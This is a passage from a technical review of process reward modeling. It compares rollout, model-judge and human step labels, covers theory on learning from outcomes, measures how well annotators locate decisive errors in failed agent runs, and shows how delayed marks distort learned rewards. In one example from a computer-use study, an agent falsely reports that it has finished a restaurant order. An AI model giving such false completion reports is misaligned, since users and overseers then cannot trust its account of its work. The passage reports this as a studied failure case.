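*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) compared hard labels from eight rollouts with the human labels in PRM800K. Labels from seven models agreed with the human ones only 61 to 67% of the time. Larger models didn't help, as a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63% and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model reached 66%.

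Their examples show both kinds of error. A reward model trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. First, they use a language model to find successful rollouts that explicitly revised the step in question, and count those rollouts as failures for that step. Then they train a reward model, replace labels that differ strongly from its predictions, and train again. After both stages, the claim that 481 is prime scored 35.8 and the correct conversion scored 89.1.

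On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 30.4 without correction to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second, about the same as the 56.5 scored by the model trained on PRM800K's human labels. Accuracy when choosing the best of eight answers rose less, from 71.5% to 75.9%. Picking the most common answer gave 75.8% without a reward model.

The first stage can still miss repairs. If six of eight rollouts succeed by repairing the error and the language model detects only five of the repairs, one success remains, so the step still counts as correct under the hard rule. The second stage relies on the reward model's own predictions, so it could reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

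### Rollouts, model judges and people

Qwen developers Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and with a language model that judged each step. They also trained a reward model on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | Correct answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
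|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two columns. Human labels produced the best error finder with the least data, but the worst choice of answers. None of the three beat picking the most common answer, which was correct 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. The best-of-eight test only checks the answer, so a good error finder loses accuracy when it marks such a solution down.

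The rollout and judge labels give the cleanest comparison because they cover the same solutions, whereas the human labels cover different solutions and problems. The human labels come from only one set of mathematical problems, yet they worked best on harder material. On Olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels accepted 87% of the correct solutions, while the model trained on rollout labels accepted 41%, as one would expect if the model generating the rollouts had often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps. On grade-school problems, the rollout labels did better than the human ones, scoring 74.0 to 68.2.

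Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more successful rollouts before counting a step as correct. A higher threshold catches more wrong steps but also marks more correct ones as wrong, and results got worse as the threshold rose. The hard rule was therefore the best they tested, even though it would miss the error in the four-step example.

They got a better result by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on a larger dataset filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose a correct answer 67.6% of the time, better than the model trained on human labels on both tests. A larger version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, but high scores there have been a poor guide to performance on the harder proofs in Hard2Verify. So combining two imperfect automatic methods can replace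 human marks on familiar problems, but not necessarily on others.

### What theory says about learning from outcomes

If outcomes contain enough information to assign credit, better algorithms might make step labels unnecessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from the true reward of each step.

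They start with $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, each with only a total reward. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible step-reward functions, they choose the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals. For any policy $\pi$, the resulting error in its estimated average reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

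The coverage coefficient $C$ compares $\pi$ with the policy that produced the data. If $\pi$ takes some action in some state 50 times as often as that policy, $C$ is at least 50. If everything else stays the same, doubling the episode length multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee by eight.

This is surprising because errors in the learned rewards could cancel out. The model might score the slip too low and the grip too high, and still get every total right. Jia and colleagues show why this does little harm. Suppose many episodes pass through the same state by different routes. The rest of each episode depends only on that state, so the total error before it and the total error after it vary independently. The two totals can sum to nearly zero in every episode only if each is nearly constant.

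In the cup example, if every loose grip leads to a slip and nothing else does, blaming the slip gives each policy the same total as blaming the grip. The learner can then rank policies correctly even if it never finds the critical moment. If some loosely held cups survive and some firmly held ones fall, the results help separate the two causes.

The proof requires that

- each recorded outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, and the true reward function is among the candidates
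- the data cover the states and actions that the new policy will use
- the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next
- the data already exist, so the learner doesn't have to explore.

Coverage is a serious problem for language models. Each new token creates a new state that contains all the earlier text, and Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole episodes. If a policy is twice as likely as the data to make each of 20 choices, $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the theorem's guarantee still holds but is of little use.

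*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies such a case, in which coverage gets exponentially worse with length. Each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, so the outcome's information about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. In one example, the signal keeps 85% of its strength per stage, and 10,000 test results can reveal the effect of a stage up to about 47 stages before the end. By the same formula, ten times as many tests would add only 14 stages. Each of these distant stages has little effect on the result, but many small effects can add up.

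Exploration can also make outcomes much less informative. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step task where the number of episodes a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if it sees only outcomes, but polynomially if it sees a reward after each step. The paper also gives an algorithm that explores efficiently from outcomes when the task has good enough coverage.

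The result by Jia and colleagues concerns the amount of data needed and does not cover how long it takes to find the best-fitting reward function. For one class of simple models, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard type of hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone. An efficient algorithm exists when the learner also sees the intermediate steps. Seeing correct steps is different from having someone mark a wrong one, but the result shows that data can contain the necessary information even when extracting it is impractical.

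Jia and colleagues also show how to turn rollouts into rewards. Using each step's advantage as its reward, which corresponds to the change in success rate in the four-step example, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. This works for rollouts from any model, however weak or good at repairing errors. Using the success rate itself as the reward can lead to the wrong policy.

Suppose a solution can start with a hard method or an easy one. The rollout model finishes the hard method 10% of the time, but the hard method always works with the right second step. The easy method succeeds 60% of the time whatever the second step is. The rollout model chooses each method half the time, so its overall success rate is 35%.

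| Step reward | Hard method, right second step | Easy method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Change in success rate | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

Adding up success rates favours the easy method, even though the hard one always works when done properly. Adding up the changes in success rate instead ranks the two methods correctly.

This makes the errors that Xie and colleagues found look less serious for some purposes. If only the final answer matters, a wrong step does little harm when the model reliably corrects it. Rollouts measure how a step affects a particular model's chance of success, while a first-error label records whether the step is correct, so a reward model trained to predict one can score poorly on a test of the other.

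### Where a human mark still adds information

Human marks can add information when the outcome label is misleading, as it is for a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on such solutions. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which are derived from final answers alone, found the error in 4% of cases. Training the same starting model on human labels raised this to 38%, though it still missed most of the errors.

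The outcome may also be missing. Many proofs, summaries and conversations have no answer that a program can check, so an algorithm can't count successful rollouts. It could ask a language model to name the failing step, but that replaces the human mark with a model's judgement. In robotics, a weld may look sound when the episode ends and crack a year later, even though an experienced welder saw the torch move too fast.

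The route can matter even when the outcome is correct and complete. Suppose the robot carries a full cup over an open laptop in every episode and never spills. It succeeds as often as a robot that goes around the laptop, so an algorithm could not learn to avoid the laptop from these results, however many episodes it had. A person can mark the problem the first time it happens.

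## How well do annotators find the decisive step?

A person can mark a problem that the outcome doesn't reveal, such as a robot carrying a full cup over a laptop, but the mark is most useful if it is on or near the right step. People can mark the wrong step because the error isn't visible yet, because they need time to react, or because they disagree about which step was decisive. All three can affect the cup episode, where the robot gripped the cup loosely at step 12 and the person marked step 17.

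### Errors that stay hidden

In computer tasks, errors often stay hidden for much longer than three steps. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six AI agents that operate desktop applications. Annotators identified the root cause of each failure and the first step at which the error became visible. The root cause was the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which it could still have completed the task. In 78.1% of cases, the error surfaced at least three steps after its root cause, and the median gap was 17 steps.

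In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Another agent counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. A misplaced click usually shows on the next screen, but a wrong count can go unnoticed through many steps that look competent.

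In Hu and colleagues' study, a program compared each run with a record of the correct values at every stage, and annotators checked the root causes it found. Most people who label rewards don't have this help. The study reports how well annotators agreed on whether a run had completed its task, but not how well they agreed on the root cause or the first visible step, so the reliability of the 17-step figure is unknown.

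Someone reading a written solution could check each step against everything before it and stop at the first one that fails. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang and colleagues argue that this can't always locate the exposure. They define two tests for each step $b_i$. The incoming test $I_i$ is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support $b_i$, and 0 otherwise. The outgoing test $O_i$ is 1 if $b_i$ is a valid basis for the next step, and 0 otherwise. A forward checker stops at the first step that fails the incoming test, while the exposure is the first step that fails either test:

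$$\tau_{\text{forward}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{exposure}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \text{ or } O_i = 0\}.$$

The exposure can come before the forward checker's stopping point but not after it, because any step that stops the forward checker also counts as an exposure. To show that the outgoing test is necessary, Wang and colleagues compare two solutions in which every step passes the incoming test. In the first, step 1 is not a valid basis for step 2, so the exposure is at step 1. The second has no exposure because every step supports the next. A forward checker gets the same results for both solutions, so it has to give the same answer.

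This proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it applies more to fallible checkers than to perfect ones. If the incoming test were perfect, a solution whose steps all passed would be correct, and step 2 might rest on the problem statement instead of step 1. A fallible checker, such as a person, may accept a wrong step because it looks plausible and become suspicious only after seeing what follows from it.

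Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, uses a language model to apply both tests. It examines a transition more closely when the tests disagree, then lists up to five possible origins. It rewrites each candidate step and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. In one medical example, a solution about a boy with type 1 diabetes makes an unsupported claim about the cause at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a forward-checking method, chose step 5, while PRO chose step 2.

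PRO was tested on 450 medical solutions, half of which contained an inserted error. With Qwen2.5-32B as the language model, it found the exact first error in 40.0% of the wrong solutions, versus 27.6% for GoV. But it accepted only 71.1% of the correct solutions, versus 81.8% for GoV, so looking ahead also caused false alarms. On arithmetic puzzles of adjustable length, GoV scored slightly higher on the shortest (99.4 to PRO's 98.4), while PRO scored clearly higher on the longest (56.5 to GoV's 46.6). This fits the idea that later evidence matters more when an error can affect more of the steps after it. Models did all the checking, so these experiments don't show how well people use the same evidence.

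### Slow reactions and stalled progress

Even when an error is visible, someone watching live will mark it late. Knox and Stone designed TAMER to spread each button press over several recent actions, because the press doesn't show which of them the trainer was reacting to. Deep TAMER, a successor from 2018, applied feedback to actions up to about four seconds old, which is 40 steps for a robot that acts ten times a second. Similarly, when emotion researchers ask people to rate continuously how a recorded speaker feels by moving a slider, the ratings typically trail the speaker's behaviour by a few seconds, because the rater has to notice a change, judge it and move the slider.

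A learner can subtract a lag like this if it is fairly constant. The timing of takeovers is harder to correct for because the person also decides how long to wait. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. For each task, they trained a reference policy and used its value estimates to examine the robot's behaviour before each takeover.

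The robot's recent progress had levelled off or reversed before people took over. This held for every participant. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions looked about equally good whether or not someone intervened, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore built a model in which the person compares the value of the robot's current state with its value $k$ steps earlier. If the value has risen by less than a threshold $\delta$, the person takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues' threshold model also makes a takeover depend on several recent steps.

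| Model of the person | Share of human interventions it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to stalled progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| Reacts to a single bad action | 45% | 11.4% |
| Intervenes at random, at the human rate | 8% | 8.4% |

The progress model did best on unseen data, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. It was also the only one of these models that ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as experiments with real people, although those experiments involved only four participants and two tasks.

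According to the study, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the instructions may explain part of the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues don't report a delay in seconds, and their value estimates may fall before a person could see anything wrong, so the data don't separate hidden errors from slow reactions. They still count against assuming that the mistake was the last action before a takeover, which is the action RLIF penalises.

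### Marking a recording

A reviewer who can pause and rewind doesn't need to react quickly and can work backwards from the failure. *CodeTracer* (2026) gives annotators a procedure for doing this with failed programming tasks. They start from the failing test, find the step that directly produced the error, and ask which earlier decision led to that step. They stop when the preceding steps contain no error, or when the cause lies outside the agent's earlier decisions.

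Even without a reaction delay, marks on a recording can be one step off. An agent's log may show the result of an action at the start of the next turn, so an annotator can easily credit the wrong turn. This happened in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a language model annotated agents' logs. The model records when the agent achieves part of its task, undoes that progress or repairs an error, and a formula converts these events into step rewards. In logs of a household simulation, the model recorded 39.6% of the credited events one turn late. The share fell to 0.7% after Chen and colleagues put each result next to the action that caused it.

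Reviewers also audited 54 annotations from live training, chosen to include difficult cases such as tasks with two objects. They judged 63% of the annotations correct. Another 22% had a minor error, typically being misaligned by one turn, and 15% had a major one, such as giving credit for seeing an object but not for picking it up. These percentages don't estimate the error rate on ordinary cases, because the sample was deliberately hard.

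In a separate test, the same model annotated 1,000 failed runs twice. The results use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators choose the same step in 70% of runs and chance would produce 10%, then $\kappa$ is 0.67. The two sets of annotations agreed with $\kappa = 0.84$ on progress, 0.68 on setbacks and 0.59 on repairs. So the model was least consistent about the events that matter most for locating an error and its correction. Consistency isn't accuracy either, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

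The 87.56% agreement in the Event2Reward comparison covered only the kind of event, and a wrong time may be harder to detect than a wrong kind. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) put wrong labels on surgery videos and used a network's prediction errors to find them. In some videos they gave a stretch of frames the wrong surgical phase, and in others they swapped two neighbouring phases. A wrongly labelled frame looked more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 92.0% of the time for wrong phases and 78.5% of the time for swapped ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A mark five steps late is a much subtler error than a swap of whole phases, and would probably be harder still to detect.

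### Do annotators choose the same step?

Agreement is highest on short, tightly structured problems. In BIG-Bench Mistake (2023), annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake in solutions to simple tasks such as arithmetic and word sorting. For ProcessBench, which contains harder mathematics, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if enough experts agreed on its first error. Its labels are therefore more reliable than a single expert's would be, but the problems that people find hardest to judge are more likely to be missing.

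The logs of AI agents are longer and messier. Much of the research on them follows Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failures by teams of AI agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes it as 126 failed runs from one system and 58 from another, each labelled with one decisive step and the agent responsible.

Later datasets report how often annotators agree. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging such systems judged failures independently, then discussed them until they agreed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the majority vote of three annotators on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. *CodeTracer* had a second person annotate a random 15% of its runs.

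| Dataset | Type of task | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, τ²-Bench | Customer service | κ = 0.91 |
| *CodeTracer* | Programming | κ = 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, SWE-Bench Pro | Programming, without the most disputed runs | κ = 0.67 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Teams of agents, before discussion | α = 0.64 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, is a measure similar to kappa. When a run has many steps, two annotators rarely choose the same one by chance, so an alpha of 0.64 means they disagree in roughly a third of cases. The same annotators agreed somewhat better on which agent was responsible (alpha 0.72).

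The SWE-Bench Pro figure is too favourable. In 24 of the original 110 runs, no two of the three annotators chose the same step. The dataset excludes those runs, so the reported agreement covers only the other 86. People who label rewards usually can't remove disagreement this way, because many episodes, including most of those from DeepMind's playhouse, have only one rater.

Some of the disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Who&When annotators look for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which may differ from the earliest step where things went wrong. In the cup episode, a firm grip at step 12 would have prevented the fall, but so would tightening the grip at step 13 or 14. An annotator who chooses step 14 has answered the Who&When question reasonably but missed the origin of the failure. In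 *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators can label every step that contributed to the failure, so they don't have to choose one. They don't count a first unsuccessful attempt as an error, because trying something out is legitimate exploration.

In continuous video, annotators must also decide where one event ends and the next begins. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked viewers to press a button at each boundary. Viewers tend to press at about the same moments, but some divide an activity much more finely than others. One person might mark "dropping the cup" as a single event, while another marks the slip and the impact separately.

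### When no single step is decisive

Agreement doesn't show that annotators are right, since they could all choose the visible symptom. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested marks by restarting an agent partway through its own failed runs. For each of 47 failed runs on programming tasks, they used an average of 331 continuations to estimate the agent's chance of success after each step. The decisive step is the one where that chance falls most.

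The decisive step was usually unremarkable. The agent was only reading something in 81% of cases and editing code in 6%. In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, often before the agent had changed any code. By the time an annotator could see a bad edit, the agent had often settled on the wrong explanation of the bug.

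A person with a background in software engineering looked for the earliest mistake in 30 of the 47 failed runs, and four language models did the same for all 47. The point of no return in the table is the step from which the agent's chance of success was reliably below 15%.

| Location of the mark | Person | Four models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Before the largest loss | 3 | 67 |
| At the largest loss | 2 | 7 |
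| After it, up to the point of no return | 8 | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 10 | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 7 | 26 |

The person placed 18 of 23 marks after the largest loss in the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured the loss directly at 10 of the steps the person had marked and found none at 5 of them. The models' marks fell both before and after the largest loss, so not every annotator is simply late.

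When GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, their answers usually weren't close. They gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs, and allowing a difference of three steps raised this only to 24.

The person's result shouldn't be read as an accuracy of 2 in 23. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for even half of the loss. In simulated repetitions, Shen and colleagues' own procedure recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. A marked step can also be a real mistake without lowering the agent's chance of success, if the agent would normally correct it or had already lost the task. The comparison still shows that telling people to mark the first mistake can force them to choose a point even when the failure has no clear starting point.

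### Biases in choosing a cause

The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that when people pick one cause from a chain of events, they credit each event according to how much it changes the probability of the outcome. By that standard, an annotator who knew the probabilities would choose the same decisive step as Shen and colleagues.

Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found that people tended to prefer the most recent cause in a chain of physical events, but preferred an earlier cause if it was a human action. For the cup, the mark might therefore depend on whether the annotator sees the grip as the robot's action or as another physical event before the slip. The experiments concerned human actions, so it is uncertain whether people treat a robot's actions the same way.

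Knowing the ending can also distort judgement. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information, an effect called outcome bias. An annotator might therefore mark a sensible risk as a mistake because the cup fell, or overlook a careless grip because the cup stayed in place. Rewinding a recording makes this bias more likely, since the reviewer has usually seen the end.

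Researchers have tested some of these possible distortions on marks for AI systems and robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether people react to single actions or to stalled progress, Chen and colleagues tested how a log's layout affects a model's marks, and Shen and colleagues tested whether annotators find mistakes in runs that succeeded. In Shen and colleagues' study, the human annotator marked a mistake in 1 of 10 such runs, while two of OpenAI's newer models each did so in 8 of 10.

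These two studies don't measure outcome bias, because neither compared marks made with and without the result. Shen and colleagues hid the result from the person, so knowing it can't explain why most of those marks were late. Chen and colleagues told their model whether each run had succeeded. Neither study tested whether annotators prefer recent causes, a preference that could explain the late marks.

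## How does a misplaced mark change the learned reward?

When marks tend to land a few steps after an error, a reward model learns to penalise whatever usually happens then. Sometimes this leaves the best policy unchanged, but in other cases the learner no longer has any reason to avoid the error.

### What a reward model learns from late marks

Let $r_t$ be the reward that step $t$ deserves, and suppose the person's mark for it arrives $d$ steps later with probability $p(d)$, whatever is happening in the episode. A designer who overlooks the delay trains the reward model to predict each mark from the state $s$ and action $a$ at the step where the mark landed. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average, so with enough data the model learns

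$$\hat r(s,a) = \sum_d p(d)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t-d} \,\big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\big].$$

If the offset is always $d$, the reward learned for action $a$ in state $s$ is the average of the rewards deserved $d$ steps before each time the system did $a$ in $s$. If the offset varies, the model learns a weighted average of the averages for each offset.

The average covers all the routes that led to $s$, and the policy determines how often the system takes each route. Two policies can therefore produce different learned rewards for the same task, even if the same person marks both sets of recordings by the same standard. If the marks are on time, the model learns $r(s,a)$ whichever policy generated the recordings.

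### A hasty action and a careful one

Suppose a robot can start a task hastily or carefully. The hasty action has a true reward of −1 and always leads to state B. The careful action has a true reward of 0 and leads to B a quarter of the time and to state C otherwise. The person penalises every hasty action one step late, when the robot is already in B.

If the robot tries each action 500 times, it reaches B 500 times after a hasty action and 125 times after a careful one. The penalty appears on 500 of these 625 visits, so the reward model gives B a penalty of 500/625 = 0.8. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around this estimate.

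For a learner that adds up future reward, the expected penalty is 0.8 after the hasty action and 0.2 after the careful one, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. A learner that uses only immediate reward learns no difference between the actions, because neither gets a penalty at the step where the robot takes it. Poole and Lee (2021) point out in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that TAMER is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, so without its correction for delay it would also learn no difference.

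The learner that adds up future reward still prefers the careful action, so its policy improves. But if the designer then collects new marks from the improved policy and trains on those, the gap shrinks. When the robot is hasty 10% of the time, 1,000 episodes contain 100 hasty arrivals at B and 225 careful ones. The penalty on B falls to 0.31 and the gap to 0.23. In general, if $h$ is the share of hasty actions, the gap is

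$$\frac{0.75\,h}{h + 0.25\,(1-h)}.$$

| Share of hasty actions in the data | Learned penalty on B | Gap between the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

As the robot acts hastily less often, the learned penalty favours the careful action by a smaller margin. Suppose the hasty action also saves time worth 0.3, and that this part of the reward is credited at the right moment. The careful action is then truly better by 0.7. Under the learned reward, the two actions are equal when the penalty gap between them is 0.3, which happens when the robot is hasty one time in seven. New marks make the hasty action score higher when the robot is hasty less often than this, and lower when it is hasty more often. Repeated rounds of marking and training would therefore push the robot back towards being hasty about 14% of the time, though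 it should never be hasty.

Checking the reward model against other recordings from the same policy may not reveal the problem. In the first round, the model predicts an average cost of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 per episode, which matches the true cost. But its predictions are wrong for other policies. For the policy that is hasty 10% of the time, it predicts a cost of 0.26 when the true cost is 0.10.

Designers have a good reason to collect new marks during training. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a learned reward is useful only near the policy whose behaviour people judged. In a tower-building experiment, the team added about 66,000 new episodes from the improved agent to the 55,000 already collected. Keeping the old data would also help in the hasty example. Equal amounts of data from the 50% and 10% policies give a gap of 0.47,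 which is better than 0.23 but still less than half of the true gap.

### When lateness is harmless

The penalty of 0.8 is an average over hasty and careful arrivals at B. A reward model that also takes the previous action as input learns a penalty of 1 at B after a hasty action and 0 after a careful one. If future reward is summed without discounting, the hasty action's total is then 1 lower than the careful action's, regardless of how often each action appears in the data.

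The theorem behind the progress reward of Nie and colleagues also applies to late marks. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if each step's reward gains a term of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The first is the same for every policy, and the usual convention sets the last to zero.

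Moving a penalty one step later adds a potential-based term to the reward. In the cup episode, the loose grip at step 12 deserves a reward of −1. Let the potential be $1/\gamma$ immediately after a loose grip and 0 at all other times.

| Step | True reward | Addition $F$ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, loose grip | −1 | $\gamma \cdot \tfrac{1}{\gamma} - 0 = 1$ | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | $\gamma \cdot 0 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma} = -\tfrac{1}{\gamma}$ | $-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}$ |

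With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty at step 13 is about −1.05, and discounting reduces it to −1 as seen from step 12. For a delay of any length $d$, the potential is

$$\Phi(h_t) = -\sum_{k=1}^{d} \gamma^{-k}\, r_{t-k},$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. This is minus the value of all the rewards that the robot has earned but not yet received. Adding $F$ removes $r_t$ from step $t$ and puts $\gamma^{-d} r_{t-d}$ there instead.

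The potential has to depend on the history because the robot may look the same one step after a loose grip as after a firm one. Ng and colleagues covered only state-based potentials, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to histories. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a similar result for the extreme case in which all the reward arrives at the end of the episode. They also need a state that includes information about earlier events.

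DeepMind's utility network has a memory of the episode so far, so it can in principle distinguish the two ways of reaching B if the difference shows in the video. A language model's state already contains all the earlier text. A robot's reward model that receives one camera image at a time can't distinguish the two ways.

Lateness can still change the best policy if the designer doesn't correct for discounting. A penalty of 1 that arrives five steps late counts for only $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ at the time of the error. If all the reward comes from marks and every mark is five steps late, the best policy stays the same, because all the rewards shrink in the same proportion. But suppose a quick, loose grip also earns an immediate bonus of 0.9. The grip's true value is −0.1, but with the late penalty its value is about 0.13, so the robot learns to grip loosely.

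The correction works for only one discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise defines potential shaping relative to a given discount. If a designer enlarges the late penalty to suit a discount factor of 0.95 and someone later trains a policy with 0.99, the penalty counts for 1.23 instead of 1.

Late marks can also fall after the episode ends. If marks are five steps late in a 20-step episode, the learner never receives the penalties for errors at steps 16 to 20. In the theorem's terms, the final potential is then not zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof by Grześ that a nonzero final potential can change the policy the learner settles on.

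The learner may need a memory too. Many algorithms train a value network on a store of episodes from earlier policies. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) show in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* that when rewards arrive late, the values a network without memory learns depend on which policies filled the store. This is the reward model's averaging problem, now in the value network. In one of their examples, such a network misjudges the actions even when the data come from the best policy. A value network that takes in all the steps since the last reward has a unique correct solution, whatever the mix of old policies, as long as every possible sequence of steps appears in the data.

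The policy itself usually doesn't need a memory. If the reward for a period is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps, a policy that looks only at the current state can be the best one, even though its values are hard to learn. Han and colleagues contrast this with a two-step task that gives a reward of 1 only if the second choice differs from the first. In that task, the policy has to remember its first choice because the reward depends on it, not because of when the reward arrives.

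Even when late marks leave the best policy unchanged, the robot may take longer to find it. Bahrpeyma describes Laud and DeJong's "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Laud and DeJong show that learning can be fast when this number is small. A mark that is five steps late can add five decisions to it.

### Marks that come too early

A memory doesn't help when the mark falls before the error. Suppose the person who penalises the hasty action clicks one step too early on the recording, while the robot is still approaching the start. Half of the approaches get a penalty, but the reward model's input at that step doesn't show which action will follow, so the model learns a penalty of 0.5 for every approach. Both actions follow the approach, so the penalty is the same for both and the gap between them is zero, even for a learner that adds up future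 reward.

A late mark still depends on what the robot chose, and a model with memory can recover that connection. An early mark is useful only if something visible at that moment predicts the error, such as an arm that is already moving too fast. Subtracting too long a delay has the same effect as marking too early, so a designer who is unsure of the delay has some reason to subtract less rather than more.

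### How other labels respond

Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error at step 6, but the annotator marks step 7. Step 6 then counts as correct and step 7 as wrong, even though step 7 may follow logically from step 6. If the annotator marks step 5 instead, training lowers the score of a correct step, but the model doesn't learn that step 6 is correct, because steps after the marked one get no label.

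When only some labels are late, the step after the error can get the lowest score even though most annotators marked the right step. Suppose that for solutions like this one, 60% of labels mark step 6 as the first error and 40% mark step 7. Under the training objective of Gadetsky and colleagues, the ideal score for step 6 is then 0.4, the share of labels on which it is correct. Step 7 gets a label only when the annotator missed the error at step 6, and that label is always "wrong", so its ideal score is 0.

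The designer can still find the right answer by using the model's scores to calculate the probability that each step is the first error. This probability is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for step 6 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for step 7. A designer who wants to locate errors should therefore compare these probabilities instead of looking for the lowest score. This works as long as annotators name the correct step more often than any other.

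A late label is still right that the solution contains an error. With the scores above, the product over all the steps is 0, as it would be with perfect labels. Misplaced labels can therefore do little damage when a reward model only chooses between finished solutions, which may be one reason why choosing the best of eight answers separates good error finders from bad ones so poorly. The exception is an error in the last step, where an annotator who is one step late has no later step to mark and may report no error.

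*SCAN* (2025) found that when automatic labelling detected an error but put it at the wrong step, the label usually came after the real error, and small misses were more common than large ones. The self-corrections that Xie and colleagues describe could produce late labels, because the search for the first error skips a step that the model repairs.

DeepMind's comparisons between two times in an episode are much less sensitive to small offsets. Suppose an episode has 100 time points and a positive mark in the middle. The mark separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of times, and each pair serves as a comparison. If the mark is three points late, it no longer separates the 50 × 3 = 150 pairs that join a time in the first half to one of the next three points, so training pulls their utilities together. It also separates 3 × 47 = 141 new pairs, although nothing changed between their two times. The remaining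 2,350 original comparisons, or 94%, are still right.

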